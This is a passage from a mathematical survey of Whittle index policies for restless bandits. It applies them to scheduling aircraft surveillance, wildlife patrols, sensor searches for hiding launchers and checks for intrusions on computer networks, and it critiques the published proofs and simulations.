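| 4 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With R = 1, the belief is also the expected reward of a visit, so the difference between the two numbers is the value of the information. A site that no aircraft has visited for a long time gets a bonus of 0.18 and would rank above a site with a guaranteed reward of 0.6, which the myopic policy would visit instead.

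The first row has no bonus because the information would not change what the planner does next. At a subsidy of 0.2, visiting the site in every round is optimal whatever the aircraft finds. At a subsidy of 0.8, another visit would not be worthwhile even if the aircraft found the site in its rewarding state.

The index never decreases as the belief increases, so when all sites have the same reward and transition probabilities, the index policy ranks them in the same order as the myopic policy. Computing the index is therefore useful only when rewards or transition probabilities differ between sites.

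### Simulations with up to 3,000 sites

Le Ny and colleagues tested the index policy on sites with random rewards and transition probabilities. They used β = 0.95 and one aircraft for every 20 sites, increasing the problem size in steps to 3,000 sites and 150 aircraft. They estimated the rewards of the index and myopic policies by simulation and calculated the upper bound by searching for the best price.

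The results appear only as a graph, in which the index policy consistently earns more than the myopic policy and comes close to the bound. Since the optimum lies between the index policy and the bound, the index policy is nearly optimal for these sites. This comparison avoids calculating the optimum, which would involve $2^{3000}$ joint states, whereas the bound needs only 3,000 single-site values for each price tried.

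The comparison with the myopic policy is less general. Le Ny and colleagues left out sites where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are close, because the two policies hardly differ there. The index policy's advantage would probably be smaller on an unfiltered random sample.

### Large numbers of targets

A rough calculation suggests why the strict limit matters less with many sites. Suppose each site's index exceeds the price in 5% of rounds, independently of the others. With 20 sites and one aircraft, the number of sites above the price has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the fleet. With 3,000 sites and 150 aircraft, the standard deviation is about 12, or 8% of the fleet.

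Whittle conjectured that the index policy becomes optimal, in terms of reward per target, as n and k grow in a fixed ratio. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that this is true only under an extra condition. They studied identical, indexable targets and long-run average reward. Hodge and Glazebrook (2010), in *Multi-action restless bandit asymptotics*, summarize the result with two inequalities:

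$$\text{index policy}\;\le\;\text{best policy}\;\le\;\text{relaxed bound}$$

As n grows, the per-target gap between the best policy and the relaxed bound vanishes, but the index policy may still fall short of the best policy by an amount per target that does not vanish.

The extra condition, known as the global attractor property, concerns the share of targets in each state. With thousands of identical targets, chance largely averages out, and these shares follow an almost predictable path described by a differential equation. The relaxed solution corresponds to one mix of states. The index policy is asymptotically optimal if the shares settle at this mix from any starting point. If they can keep cycling instead, the index policy may lose reward however many targets there are.

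Weber and Weiss constructed an example in which this happens, but their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses tiny. In *Addendum to 'On an index policy for restless bandits'* (1991), they proved that the condition always holds for targets with three states. This proof does not cover the aircraft sites, because the planner sees only beliefs, which can take more than three values. In the closest result that Niño-Mora's review describes, Ouyang and colleagues proved that the index policy is asymptotically optimal for two classes of persistent two-state radio channels under a different condition, which can be checked numerically.

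Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2020), in *Exponential Convergence Rate for the Asymptotic Optimality of Whittle Index Policy*, proved that where the global attractor property holds, the index policy's loss per target shrinks exponentially with n, except in certain singular cases. The loss shrinks this fast even though the shares of targets in each state still fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt n$. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, explain that near the ideal mix, the reward and the average movement of targets depend linearly on the shares, so fluctuations up and down cancel on average.

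The global attractor property is hard to check for a given problem, and it fails more often than early experiments suggested. Hong, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits*, report that up to 20% of cases lacked it in some classes of random problems with sparse transitions and rewards. This does not contradict Weber and Weiss on the size of the losses, because a population that fails to settle may still earn almost as much.

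Researchers have since removed the condition by using policies without an index. In *Restless Bandits with Average Reward*, Hong, Xie and colleagues (2023) simulate an ideal version of each target, which follows the relaxed solution without any strict limit, and steer the real targets towards the simulated ones. The loss per target is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. In discrete time, this requires assuming that a real target and its simulated version can return to the same state. The 2024 paper removes this assumption too. Its policies select a group of targets that can nearly all take their ideal actions within the limit, and gradually expand the group until it includes almost every target.

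Two conditions remain, both on a single target that follows the relaxed solution. Its long-run behaviour must not depend on its starting state (the unichain condition), and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle (aperiodicity). To see why aperiodicity is necessary, suppose that n sites switch state every round, all of them are rewarding in even rounds, and there are n/2 aircraft. The relaxed solution visits every site in even rounds and none in odd rounds. Under the strict limit, the aircraft can collect only half the rewards, however large n is. Weber and Weiss did not need aperiodicity because they worked in continuous time, where targets do not all switch at the same moment.

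The theorems so far assume identical targets, but ships and nature reserves differ. Hong, Zhang and colleagues cite a recent proof that a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$ is also achievable when every target has its own transition probabilities and rewards. For discounted rewards, as in the aircraft model, other policies achieve the same order without the attractor condition. But the bounds on their loss grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − β)², which is 400 at β = 0.95, so they may guarantee little for a moderate number of targets. These results are consistent with PSPACE-hardness because the number of states per target stays fixed and the policies are only nearly optimal.

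### What perfect detection buys

The table of indices above lists the first few beliefs a planner can hold about a site after a visit. Under perfect detection, a belief depends only on the state the aircraft last saw and the number of rounds since. Le Ny points out that a planner could track these two facts instead of the belief. After ten rounds there are at most 21 possible beliefs, with two for each round in which the last visit could have occurred and one if there was no visit.

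This also makes the index formula possible. The value of a visit involves $J$ at only two beliefs, $q_1$ and $q_0$, whatever the belief was before. Once the cutoff is known, two linear equations determine $J(q_1)$ and $J(q_0)$, and everything else follows from them.

Some of this advantage disappears with more than two hidden states. In the model in *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability* (Liu and Jia, 2026), a visit still resets the belief to one row of the transition matrix, so five states give only five possible beliefs for each number of rounds since the last visit. But a belief over more than two states is not a single number, so the boundary between visiting and resting is a surface instead of a cutoff, and there is no known formula for it. Liu and Jia approximate it by comparing the two actions over $t$ rounds. They prove that if the target is indexable, the error in the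 index shrinks in proportion to $\beta^t$. Across 2,715 three-state test problems with rewards between 0 and 1, 95% of errors were below 0.022 with one round of lookahead and below 0.0009 with eight.

With noisy signals, the belief after a visit still depends on the belief before it. Suppose a patrol from the ranger post finds nothing in an area. If the belief that the area was busy was 0.20 before the patrol, it is 0.14 the next morning. A belief of 0.50 falls to 0.22, and one of 0.90 falls to 0.42. With perfect detection, all three would fall to 0.10. The belief before the patrol also depends on earlier patrols and their findings. With three possible outcomes per round, a single area has 59,049 possible histories after ten rounds, and almost every one can lead to a different belief.

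The proof of indexability also fails with noisy signals, because the belief after a patrol then depends on the belief before it. This makes the value of a patrol convex in p rather than linear, so it can dip below the value of staying away between two beliefs at which a patrol is optimal. Convexity alone therefore no longer guarantees a single cutoff, and proving indexability requires a different argument or extra conditions.

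## Wildlife patrols planned one target at a time

The proof that aircraft sites are indexable fails when signals are noisy, so ranking wildlife areas by index requires a different argument. Qian and colleagues give two conditions under which a target with two levels of intensity and two findings is indexable. For other targets, they give a numerical test. They then plan patrols with the Whittle index and compare the results with those of other policies in simulations.

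### A wildlife target under a subsidy

As with the aircraft, the defender considers one target at a time and receives a subsidy λ for each round in which it is passive. The value of a belief b is the larger of two expressions, the first for leaving the target alone and the second for sending a patrol:

$$J(b)=\max\Big\{\lambda+\beta J(b_0),\;\;\sum_s b(s)\sum_o O(s,o)\,R(o)+\beta\sum_o P(o\mid b)\,J(b_o')\Big\}$$

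Here $b_0$ is the next belief without a patrol, $b_o'$ is the next belief after a patrol that results in finding $o$, and $P(o\mid b)$ is the probability of that finding.

In this model an index can be negative, which never happens with the aircraft. Suppose rangers never report false signs and know that an area is quiet today. A patrol there would find nothing and would make poaching less likely tomorrow, so later patrols would catch fewer poachers. The defender therefore does better by staying away, even without a subsidy.

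Every index lies between −9 and 1 when each patrol that finds an attack earns one point and β = 0.9. Staying away today can lead to at most one point in every later round, a discounted total of 9, so a patrol is always better if leaving the target alone loses more than 9 points. Leaving it alone is always better if doing so earns more than 1 point.

### Two conditions for indexability

Both theorems assume that intensity tends to persist and that a patrol is more likely to find an attack when intensity is high. The persistence of a transition matrix is the difference between the chance of high intensity tomorrow if it is high today and the same chance if it is low today. A persistence of 0.9 means that a difference between two beliefs shrinks by a tenth each round. Let α be the larger of the persistences of T1 and T0. The target is indexable if at least one of these conditions holds:

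- β ≤ 0.5.
- αβ ≤ 0.5 and $T_1(1,1)\le T_0(0,1)$.

The first condition places no restriction on the poachers' behavior, but the defender must discount future arrests very heavily. At β = 0.5 and one round a day, the defender values an arrest a week from now at less than 1% of an arrest today.

The second condition allows a patient defender but restricts how poachers behave. At β = 0.9, α can be at most 0.56, so old information has to lose its value quickly. The inequality between the matrices also means that a patrolled busy area must be no more likely to be busy tomorrow than an unpatrolled quiet one. If patrols had no effect, T1 and T0 would be equal, and the inequality would contradict the assumption that intensity persists. The second condition therefore never applies where the defender only watches, as at the aircraft sites.

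The table applies the conditions at β = 0.9 to an area at the ranger post and to the two targets that Qian and colleagues made up:

| | Ranger post | Target 0 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| $T_1(1,1)$: high intensity, patrol | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| $T_0(0,1)$: low intensity, no patrol | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Condition met | Neither | Neither | Second |

Target 1 meets the second condition exactly at its limit. If $T_1(1,1)$ were 0.61 instead of 0.60, the theorem would no longer apply, and no one could distinguish those two values from a realistic patrol log. Target 0 fails the condition by a wide margin because its poachers react slowly to patrols. The theorems guarantee its indexability only when β is at most 0.5.

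### Why the conditions are sufficient

Qian proves both theorems in the thesis by comparing how much a higher subsidy adds to the value of each action. If it always adds at least as much to the value of leaving the target alone as to the value of patrolling it, raising the subsidy can never make patrolling the better choice where it was not already.

Suppose the subsidy rises by ε. The value of leaving the target alone today rises by at least ε, because the defender collects the increase immediately. The value of patrolling today rises by at most εβ/(1 − β), because the defender gains nothing extra today and at most ε in each later round. If β ≤ 0.5, this is no more than ε, which proves the first theorem. The argument also holds for targets with more than two levels and findings.

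At β = 0.9, the same bound would allow a patrol to gain up to 9ε. The overhaul in the aircraft section gains exactly this much, because the defender never has to visit the machine again. The second theorem must show that a patrol against poachers cannot have such an effect.

Its proof first establishes a threshold policy. Let x be the belief that intensity is high, and let $\Delta=O(1,1)-O(0,1)$ be how much high intensity raises a patrol's chance of finding an attack. By induction on the number of rounds left, Qian shows that the value J rises with x, with a slope of at most Δ/(1 − αβ). The value of leaving the target alone then has a slope of at most αβΔ/(1 − αβ), because discounting and the transition both shrink differences in belief. If αβ ≤ 0.5, this bound is at most Δ. The value of a patrol has a slope of at least Δ from today's expected reward alone, so the advantage of a patrol grows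 with x, and there is a single cutoff above which a patrol is better.

The rest of the proof concerns g(x), the amount by which J(x) rises when the subsidy rises by ε. A second induction shows that g falls as x rises, as one would expect if the defender leaves quiet targets alone more often and so collects more subsidies there. It also shows that g(0) exceeds g(1) by at most ε. When the subsidy rises by ε, the value of leaving the target alone today rises by ε plus β times g at the next belief, while the value of patrolling it rises by β times an average of g over the possible next beliefs. Since g varies by at most ε, the first increase is larger than the second by at least (1 − β)ε.

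The inequality between the matrices is necessary for only one case of this induction, in which the defender leaves a target at x = 0 alone but patrols one at x = 1. In that case

$$g(0)-g(1)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\beta\big[g(T_0(0,1))-g(T_1(1,1))\big]$$

If $T_0(0,1)$ is at least as large as $T_1(1,1)$, the expression in brackets is zero or negative, because g falls as the belief rises. Otherwise it may be positive, and the induction fails. The target may still be indexable.

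### Targets outside the conditions

Other results suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits* (Meshram, Manjunath and Gopalan, 2016) studies the same kind of target, with two hidden states, noisy binary signals and transitions that depend on the action. Its motivating examples are communication channels and online advertisements, which can bore a user who sees them too often. The paper proves exact indexability only for β below 1/3 and, for states that tend to persist, only if persistence is at most 0.2 under both actions. The theorems of Qian and colleagues are stronger. Meshram and colleagues get a lower limit on β because they add two quantities where subtracting one from the other would have given a tighter bound.

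But Meshram and colleagues also computed the values numerically for a range of parameters, with β as high as 0.99, and found a single cutoff every time. They conjecture that there is always one, and believe that indexability holds more generally. Target 0 belongs to the class they studied, so this is some evidence that it is indexable.

Less is known about targets with more levels. For wildlife sensors with perfect detection, Krishna and colleagues derive a condition for a threshold policy when activity moves up or down by at most one level per round. With four or more levels, each step up must raise the advantage of an immediate visit by at least β/(1 − β) times the whole range of rewards, or nine times the range at β = 0.9. But these increases can total no more than the range, so with M levels the condition can hold only if β is at most 1/M. Krishna and colleagues note that a threshold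 policy at each subsidy would still not prove indexability, because the cutoff must also move in the right direction as the subsidy rises.

### A numerical test

For targets that the theorems do not cover, Qian and colleagues propose a numerical test. The defender chooses a grid of subsidies between the two limits and solves the single-target problem for each subsidy. As in the joint problem, the solution is a set of vectors, but here each vector has only one entry per level of intensity. Each vector belongs to a plan that starts either with a patrol or without one. The passive set is the set of beliefs where the best vector belongs to a plan that starts without a patrol.

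For each pair of neighbouring subsidies, the defender then checks whether the passive set at the lower one lies inside the passive set at the higher one. With two levels this only requires comparing intervals. With more levels, a belief is a list of several numbers, and Qian and colleagues use a mixed-integer program. Its continuous unknowns describe the belief, and its whole-number unknowns are zeros and ones that select the best vector at each subsidy. The program minimizes

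$$a_{\text{low}}-a_{\text{high}}$$

where $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{high}}$ are the optimal actions at the lower and higher subsidy, with 1 for a patrol and 0 for none. A minimum of −1 means that there is a belief at which the higher subsidy turns the target from passive to active, so the target fails the test. If the minimum is 0 or 1, no such belief exists for this pair of subsidies.

The program checks every possible belief, but only at the subsidies on the grid. Suppose that neighbouring subsidies are 0.41 and 0.42, and that at some belief it is best to patrol at subsidies up to 0.412, stay away up to 0.415, patrol again up to 0.418 and stay away from then on. The target isn't indexable, but the test misses this because it checks only 0.41, where patrolling is best, and 0.42, where staying away is best. A finer grid makes such a miss less likely but still possible, and it requires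 more computation. Between −9 and 1, steps of 0.1 require solving 101 single-target problems, and steps of 0.01 require 1,001. The solutions are also approximate, because value iteration stops after a finite number of iterations, so the test may misclassify beliefs close to a cutoff.

Liu and Jia, whose model assumes perfect detection, look for several subsidies that make the two actions equally good at a given belief. They accept the target if all those they find agree within a small tolerance. All of their three-level test problems passed. This check can miss violations at beliefs they did not examine, while the test of Qian and colleagues can miss those at subsidies between grid points.

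Qian and colleagues do not report the result of their test for target 0. Their simulations are informative whatever the result, because the rewards of a patrol schedule do not depend on whether the indices used to make it are well defined.

### Finding the top k

The defender can compute an index by binary search. Each step solves the single-target problem at the subsidy halfway between the current limits. The index is above that subsidy if a patrol is optimal and at or below it otherwise, so each step halves the interval. Starting from −9 and 1, ten steps narrow the interval to about 0.01, so finding all n indices to this accuracy requires solving 10n single-target problems.

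To place k patrols, however, the defender only needs to know which k targets have the highest indices. Qian and colleagues therefore search for all k together, testing every undecided target at the same subsidy at each step. If the number of targets where a patrol is optimal is no greater than the number of patrols left, all of those targets get one, and the search continues at lower subsidies. If there are more such targets than patrols left, the targets where a patrol isn't optimal drop out, and the search continues at higher subsidies.

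For example, suppose five areas A to E have indices of 0.62, 0.48, 0.41, 0.30 and −0.20, which the post does not know, and there are two patrols:

| Subsidy tested | Undecided areas | Patrol optimal in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | A, B, C, D, E | All five | Too many, go higher |
| −1.5 | A, B, C, D, E | All five | Too many, go higher |
| −0.25 | A, B, C, D, E | All five | Too many, go higher |
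| 0.375 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | D and E drop out |
| 0.688 | A, B, C | None | Go lower |
| 0.531 | A, B, C | A | A gets a patrol |
| 0.453 | B, C | B | B gets a patrol |

This requires solving 28 single-target problems, compared with 50 for computing each index to within 0.01. The post never computes the exact indices, and it stops working on D and E as soon as they are ruled out.

The published procedure has no rule for ties. If two areas have the same matrices and the same belief, they have the same index, so no subsidy can separate them. When only one of them can get a patrol, the search never ends. This could easily happen on the first morning, when a post may have the same estimate for several areas. The obvious remedy is to stop the search once the interval is narrow enough and choose among the remaining areas at random.

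In tests by Qian and colleagues, the running time grew linearly with the number of targets and stayed below 1,500 seconds for up to 20 targets. It was about the same whether there were patrols for a quarter, half or three quarters of the targets. Linear growth is expected because each target adds a problem whose size does not depend on n.

A post that plans every day could save more time by storing its results. The search always starts with the same subsidies, and solving a single-target problem gives the best action at every belief. As long as the matrices stay the same, the post can look up most answers on later days.

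### Simulations with two targets

Qian and colleagues measured each policy by its discounted reward over 20 rounds at β = 0.9, averaged over 500 simulated runs. With two targets and one patrol, they could compare the index policy with the exact solution of the joint problem:

| Policy | Average reward | Shortfall from exact |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.6534 | 16.6% |
| Myopic | 3.1384 | 1.3% |
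| POMCP (simulated look-ahead) | 3.1694 | 0.3% |
| Whittle index | 3.1740 | 0.2% |
| Exact solution | 3.1798 | – |

They describe the index policy and POMCP as much better than the myopic policy, but the myopic policy is only 1.3% worse than the exact solution. The myopic policy also uses beliefs, which random choice ignores, so most of the benefit of planning in this example comes from using them.

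The differences among the top four may even be due to chance, and only the advantage over random choice is clearly larger than the noise. Qian and colleagues give no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. If each find is worth one point, the exact policy's reward corresponds to a find in about 36% of rounds. If rounds were independent, one run's total would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, and an average over 500 runs would have a standard error of about 0.05. The myopic policy and the exact solution differ by only 0.04. With separate random numbers for each policy, it would take about 6,000 runs to make that difference twice its standard error, and almost 300,000 to do the same for the difference between the index policy and the exact solution. Far fewer runs would be enough if the same random numbers were used for every policy, but Qian and colleagues do not say whether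 they did this.

### When the myopic policy does badly

Qian and colleagues built the pair of target 0 and target 1 as an example in which the myopic policy fails. On this pair, it earns about as much as random choice and much less than the index policy. The results appear only in a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 4, with all policies between 4 and 6, so the differences look larger than they are. The example still shows that the myopic policy's loss is not always as small as in the first simulation.

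This follows from the matrices. Suppose both beliefs start at 0.5. A patrol has a 50% chance of finding an attack at target 1 and a 45% chance at target 0, so the myopic policy starts at target 1. It tries target 0 only after two empty patrols in a row. If the first patrol at target 0 is also empty, the belief there drops to 0.17. The policy then returns to target 1 for more than 30 rounds, longer than the whole simulation. It stays because the chance of a find at target 1 never falls below 44%, however many patrols there are empty, and the belief about target 0 rises very slowly toward the roughly 0.49 needed to match that.

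The index ranks the two targets in the opposite order. Without a patrol, the belief about target 0 stays at 0.5, so once it is right to leave the target alone, it remains right. Its index is therefore the highest average reward per round that the rangers can get from a series of patrols they can end at any time, as in Gittins's formula. The first patrol has a 45% chance of a find. The chance rises to 66% after one find and 71% after two, because poachers at target 0 rarely leave. If the rangers stay as long as the belief is above 0.5, they average about 0.58 points per round, so the index is about 0.58.

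At target 1, the index for a belief of 0.5 is below 0.46, although a patrol has an even chance of a find. The belief there is at least 0.6 after a round without a patrol and at most 0.6 after a round with one. A patrol today makes tomorrow's patrol less productive, and the index includes this loss. Even at a belief of 0.6, where the chance of a find is 54%, the index is only about 0.46. Target 1 is therefore worth patrolling only occasionally, after poaching has built up again, and the myopic policy sends patrols there far too often.

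So part of the index policy's advantage in this example comes from letting poaching recover before the next visit, which helps only because the policy is rewarded for finding poaching.

### Ten targets without a benchmark

With ten targets, Qian and colleagues could no longer compute the exact solution. They compared the other four policies for one, two and three patrols, with two and then three levels of intensity and findings. In both settings the index policy earned the most, POMCP and the myopic policy slightly less, and random choice far less. The results again appear only as graphs, without margins of error.

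Such a comparison can rank policies, but it can't show how close the best one is to the optimum. If the index policy beats the myopic policy by 3%, for instance, both might be within 5% of the optimum or about 20% below it. Near-optimal results with two targets don't establish that a policy is near-optimal with more, because one patrol and two targets allow only one wrong choice per round, while three patrols and ten targets allow 119.

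The relaxed problem from the aircraft section would have provided an upper bound with little extra computation, because the search for the top k already solves the single-target problems that the bound requires. A small gap would have shown that the index policy was nearly optimal, as it did for the aircraft, but a large gap could mean either that the policy is poor or that the bound is loose. In Niño-Mora's experiments with unreliable radio signals, the gap to such a bound was sometimes substantial even though the index policy usually did better than the policies it was compared with. A near-exact solution for an intermediate case, such as six targets and two patrols, would help determine whether a large gap came from the policy or the bound.

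The choice of matrices also limits the results. Each setting is a single example, and the myopic policy looks good in one of the two-target examples but poor in the other. Testing a random sample of matrices, or a set estimated from several reserves, would show how often planning beyond the current round is worth the effort.

These planning experiments also give every policy the true matrices. A ranger post would have to use estimates, and the index policy may be more sensitive than the myopic policy to errors in those estimates. The myopic policy uses the matrices only to update its beliefs and predict today's finds, whereas the index policy also uses them to predict how poaching will respond to patrols many rounds ahead.

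## Targets that hide and computers under intrusion

In the wildlife simulations, part of the index policy's advantage came from staying away until there was more poaching to find. Whether that is good planning depends on the defender's aim, which differs between two other models. In one, the defender earns a reward only for catching missile launchers, while in the other, the defender receives a penalty for every infected computer, detected or not.

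### Launchers that hide from searches

Niño-Mora and Villar (2012), in *Sensor Scheduling for Hunting Elusive Hiding Targets*, model k sensors that search for n targets, each at its own known site. Their motivating example is mobile missile launchers, with the sensors on unmanned aircraft. A launcher can fire only while exposed, which is also the only time a sensor can find it. Searching a site makes its target more likely to hide or to stay in hiding. A sensor misses an exposed target with probability μ and never gives a false alarm. When a sensor finds a target, the defender destroys it and collects a reward, and the site drops out of the problem. The defender may leave sensors idle, whereas the patrol model requires exactly k patrols every round.

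Let state 0 mean in hiding and state 1 exposed, and let x be the belief that the target is exposed. After a search that finds nothing, the next belief is

$$x'=T_1(0,1)+\big[T_1(1,1)-T_1(0,1)\big]\,\frac{\mu x}{1-(1-\mu)x}$$

The fraction is the belief updated by Bayes' rule after the empty search, and the rest of the formula accounts for the target's next move. Without a search, the next belief is $T_0(0,1)+[T_0(1,1)-T_0(0,1)]\,x$.

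A misprint in the published model makes a hiding target more likely to come out after a search than without one, which contradicts the description of the targets and the numerical examples. The condition should be $T_1(0,1)<T_0(0,1)$.

In one of the examples, a hidden target becomes exposed with probability 0.3 after a search and 0.5 without one. An exposed target stays exposed with probability 0.5 after a search that misses it and 0.9 without a search. The probability μ that a search misses an exposed target is 0.05. If nobody has searched for a long time, the belief that the target is exposed is 0.83, so a search succeeds with probability 0.79. If the search fails, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 0.20, and accounting for the target's next move raises it to 0.34.

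The defender can now search again or wait. A second search succeeds with probability 0.32, and if it fails, a third succeeds with probability 0.29. Together they catch the target 52% of the time. But if the defender rests the site for one round, the belief rises to 0.64, and a search then catches the target 60% of the time. So resting first is better, even if searching costs nothing, unless the defender is in a hurry. Counting only these two rounds, searching immediately is better if β is below about 0.79.

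As in the patrol model, the Whittle index can be negative, in which case the sensor should stay idle. This happens here at low beliefs and high β. When the belief is above the long-run level for an unsearched site, which is 0.83 here, the index equals the expected immediate reward. The defender gains nothing by waiting, because such a belief would only fall.

### Thirty targets

Niño-Mora and Villar tested the index policy on 30 identical targets, all known to be exposed at the start, with μ = 0.3, a reward of 1 per catch and no search costs. These targets react strongly. After a search that misses it, an exposed target hides with probability 0.97, and a target in hiding comes out with probability only 0.001. Without a search, "reckless" targets come out of hiding with probability 0.95 and "cautious" ones with probability 0.35. Exposed targets that nobody searches for hide with probability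 0.03. (The paper has 0.003, but its long-run exposure levels of 97% and 92% require 0.03.)

Because the targets are identical, the index policy and the myopic policy rank them in the same order and differ only when the index policy leaves a sensor idle. With one sensor, all policies earned the same reward, but as the number of sensors grew, the index policy did better and the others did worse. A few sensors have to leave most targets alone in every round, whereas many sensors can search for all of them and keep every surviving target in hiding.

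With 30 sensors, the rewards can be calculated by hand. The myopic policy searches every remaining site in every round, which earns a discounted 0.725 per target at β = 0.99. For reckless targets, the index policy alternates between searching and resting after a miss, which earns 0.991. The totals are 21.8 and 29.7, a gain of 37%, close to the largest gain that Niño-Mora and Villar report, 36.48%. A rule against searching the same site twice in a row would capture nearly all of this gain.

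At β = 0.99, the index policy came close to the relaxed upper bound with about 12 sensors for reckless targets and about 8 for cautious ones. With fewer sensors, a gap to the bound is weak evidence that the policy is far from optimal, because the relaxed problem limits only the discounted total of searches. For one sensor that total is 100, so the relaxed planner could search all 30 sites in the first round.

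The reported hunting times are harder to interpret. With 30 sensors and reckless targets, the average is 1.9 rounds under the index policy and 374 under the myopic policy. These are close to the expected times to catch a single target, which are 1.9 rounds with alternating searches and 417 with constant searching. But with one sensor, the reported average under the index policy is 6.2 rounds. One sensor can catch at most one target per round, so catching all 30 takes at least 30 rounds, and the average target waits at least 15.5. The figures for 30 sensors are therefore more trustworthy than those for small fleets.

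### When the hunting index is well defined

Using a conservation-law method, Niño-Mora and Villar derive indexability for every β below a critical value, which is larger than

$$\frac{1}{2-(1-\mu)(1-\varphi)}$$

where φ is the belief that a long run of empty searches leads to. For the 30 targets this is about 0.77, so the simulations at β = 0.99 lie outside the range that the theorem is sure to cover. The result also relies on the index being continuous in the belief. Niño-Mora and Villar have numerical evidence for this, but say that proving it for low and intermediate beliefs needs further research.

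A high β causes difficulty because a search today can save searches later. Suppose the defender knows that one of the 30 targets is exposed and will search for it in every round once it starts. Catching the target takes 417 searches on average if the defender starts now, but 447 if it starts a round later, because the target may hide in the meantime. A charge for each search could then be a reason to search today, much as a subsidy for rest could be a reason to overhaul a machine. The method requires that a search today always adds to the discounted number of searches. Niño-Mora and Villar point out that this requirement fails only at beliefs above the long-run level for an unsearched site. The belief about a target may start above that level, as it does in the simulations, but once it drops below, it never returns.

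Villar (2015), in *Indexability and Optimal Index Policies for a Class of Reinitialising Restless Bandits*, gets a stronger result for a related class, in which a target's state gets worse for the defender during a search and returns to its starting point after a rest. Villar proves indexability, gives the index in closed form, and shows that the index policy is optimal for the undiscounted total reward. The policy then amounts to a rotation that searches each target once each time its turn comes. Reckless targets nearly fit this class, since one round of rest makes them about 95% likely to be exposed.

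Less is known about targets that react by changing how they move. According to *Non-Myopic Beam Scheduling for Multiple Smart-Target Tracking in Phased Array Radar Networks*, indexability has been established for this kind of radar tracking only when a single number describes the tracking uncertainty and the target always follows the same motion model.

### Computers that stay infected until someone checks

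Liu and Zhao consider n components of a computer network, such as servers or subnets, of which the defender can check k per round. Attacks on different components are independent. An infected component stays infected until a check finds it, and the defender loses c in every round until then. Checks are always accurate. A repaired component is healthy for the next round and then open to attack again. Checking a healthy component also helps, because the defender installs updates that renew its resistance to attack.

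Let p(t) be the probability that a component is infected t rounds after a check found it healthy. If an attack succeeds with a constant probability q per round, then $p(t)=1-(1-q)^t$, but Liu and Zhao allow any sequence that rises with time. A repaired component is safe for its first round, so its probability of infection is p(t − 1). As with the aircraft, the defender needs to remember only the last finding and its age. The aim is to minimize the long-run average cost, without discounting.

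For a single component, a subsidy λ for every unchecked round is equivalent to a price of λ per check. Suppose the defender waits t rounds after finding the component healthy. It is then best to wait t + 1 rounds after a repair, so each check finds an infection with probability p(t), and the average time between checks is t + p(t). The average cost per round, including checks, is

$$\frac{\lambda+c\sum_{s=1}^{t}p(s)}{t+p(t)}$$

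The index is the price at which waiting t rounds and waiting t + 1 rounds cost the same. Setting the two averages equal gives

$$\lambda(t)=c\left[\frac{p(t+1)\,\big(t+p(t)\big)}{1+p(t+1)-p(t)}-\sum_{s=1}^{t}p(s)\right]$$

After a repair, the index is λ(t − 1), with λ(0) = 0. The components are indexable for any rising p(t), and the formula holds if each round adds less to the probability of infection than the one before.

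If attacks succeed with constant probability q, the index of a long-neglected component approaches c/q, where c is the number of points lost per round while it is infected and 1/q is the average number of healthy rounds after a repair. Suppose server A loses 3 points a round when infected and attacks on it succeed with probability 0.6, while server B loses 2 points and attacks on it succeed with probability 0.1. If both are almost certainly infected, the myopic policy repairs A because it is losing more points now. The index policy repairs B, whose index is 20 compared with 5 for A, because A will probably be infected again almost immediately.

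### A rotation that is optimal

When all components have the same cost and the same p(t), the index policy checks the k components most likely to be infected. Liu and Zhao show that the defender can do this with a queue. Each round, the defender checks the k components at the front and moves them to the back. Those that needed repair go at the very end, because they cannot be infected in the next round. The lemma's wording suggests the opposite order, but its proof puts them last. Once the initial order is set, the defender can run the queue without knowing the attack rates or the costs.

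This policy minimizes the expected total cost over any number of rounds. The proof works backwards from the last round and uses the fact that expected future cost rises with each component's probability of infection. So if the defender plans to check one component but not another that is more likely to be infected, swapping the two never raises the expected cost.

If k divides n, the queue is a fixed rotation. With six components and two checks per round, the same pairs are checked every three rounds, regardless of the results. The results matter only when the rotation splits a pair, as with five components, where one of the two must wait an extra round.

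Liu and Zhao have only numerical results for components that differ. With four components and one check per round, the index policy was close to the optimum over a short horizon. With eight components and two checks, it led to smaller losses than the myopic policy, and the difference grew over time.

Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2019), in *Restless bandits with controlled restarts*, prove indexability for a broader class of processes that restart when the planner chooses them. This class has uses in machine repair, surveillance and clinical care.

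Imperfect detection would remove much of this simplicity. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) notes that false alarms and missed attacks make such a problem a POMDP and greatly complicate the optimal policy. The last finding and its age would no longer be enough to determine the belief, and a clean result could send an infected component to the back of the queue.

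### Catches compared with damage

The hunting model rewards catches and ignores what launchers do while exposed. Suppose instead that there is a penalty of 1 point for every round in which a launcher is exposed, because it could fire. With 30 sensors, 30 reckless launchers and β = 0.99, the index policy for catches leads to a discounted penalty of about 43. Constant searching leads to a penalty of only 31, although it catches far fewer launchers in the near future. It wastes sensors in the original hunt, but it is better at preventing launches because a launcher that survives a search usually goes into hiding, and constant searching keeps it there for about 1,000 rounds on average.

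Rewarding the defender for catches does less harm in the intrusion model. An infected computer yields only one catch however long the defender waits, and it cannot be infected again until someone repairs it. In the long run, the number of infections found per round must equal the number of new ones. If the attack probability q is constant, that number is q times the share of rounds in which the component is healthy. A defender who earns 1 point per catch therefore behaves like one penalized for damage, with each component's damage weighted by its q. These weights are wrong if a rarely attacked server holds the most valuable data, but for identical components, rewarding catches and penalizing damage lead to the same policy.

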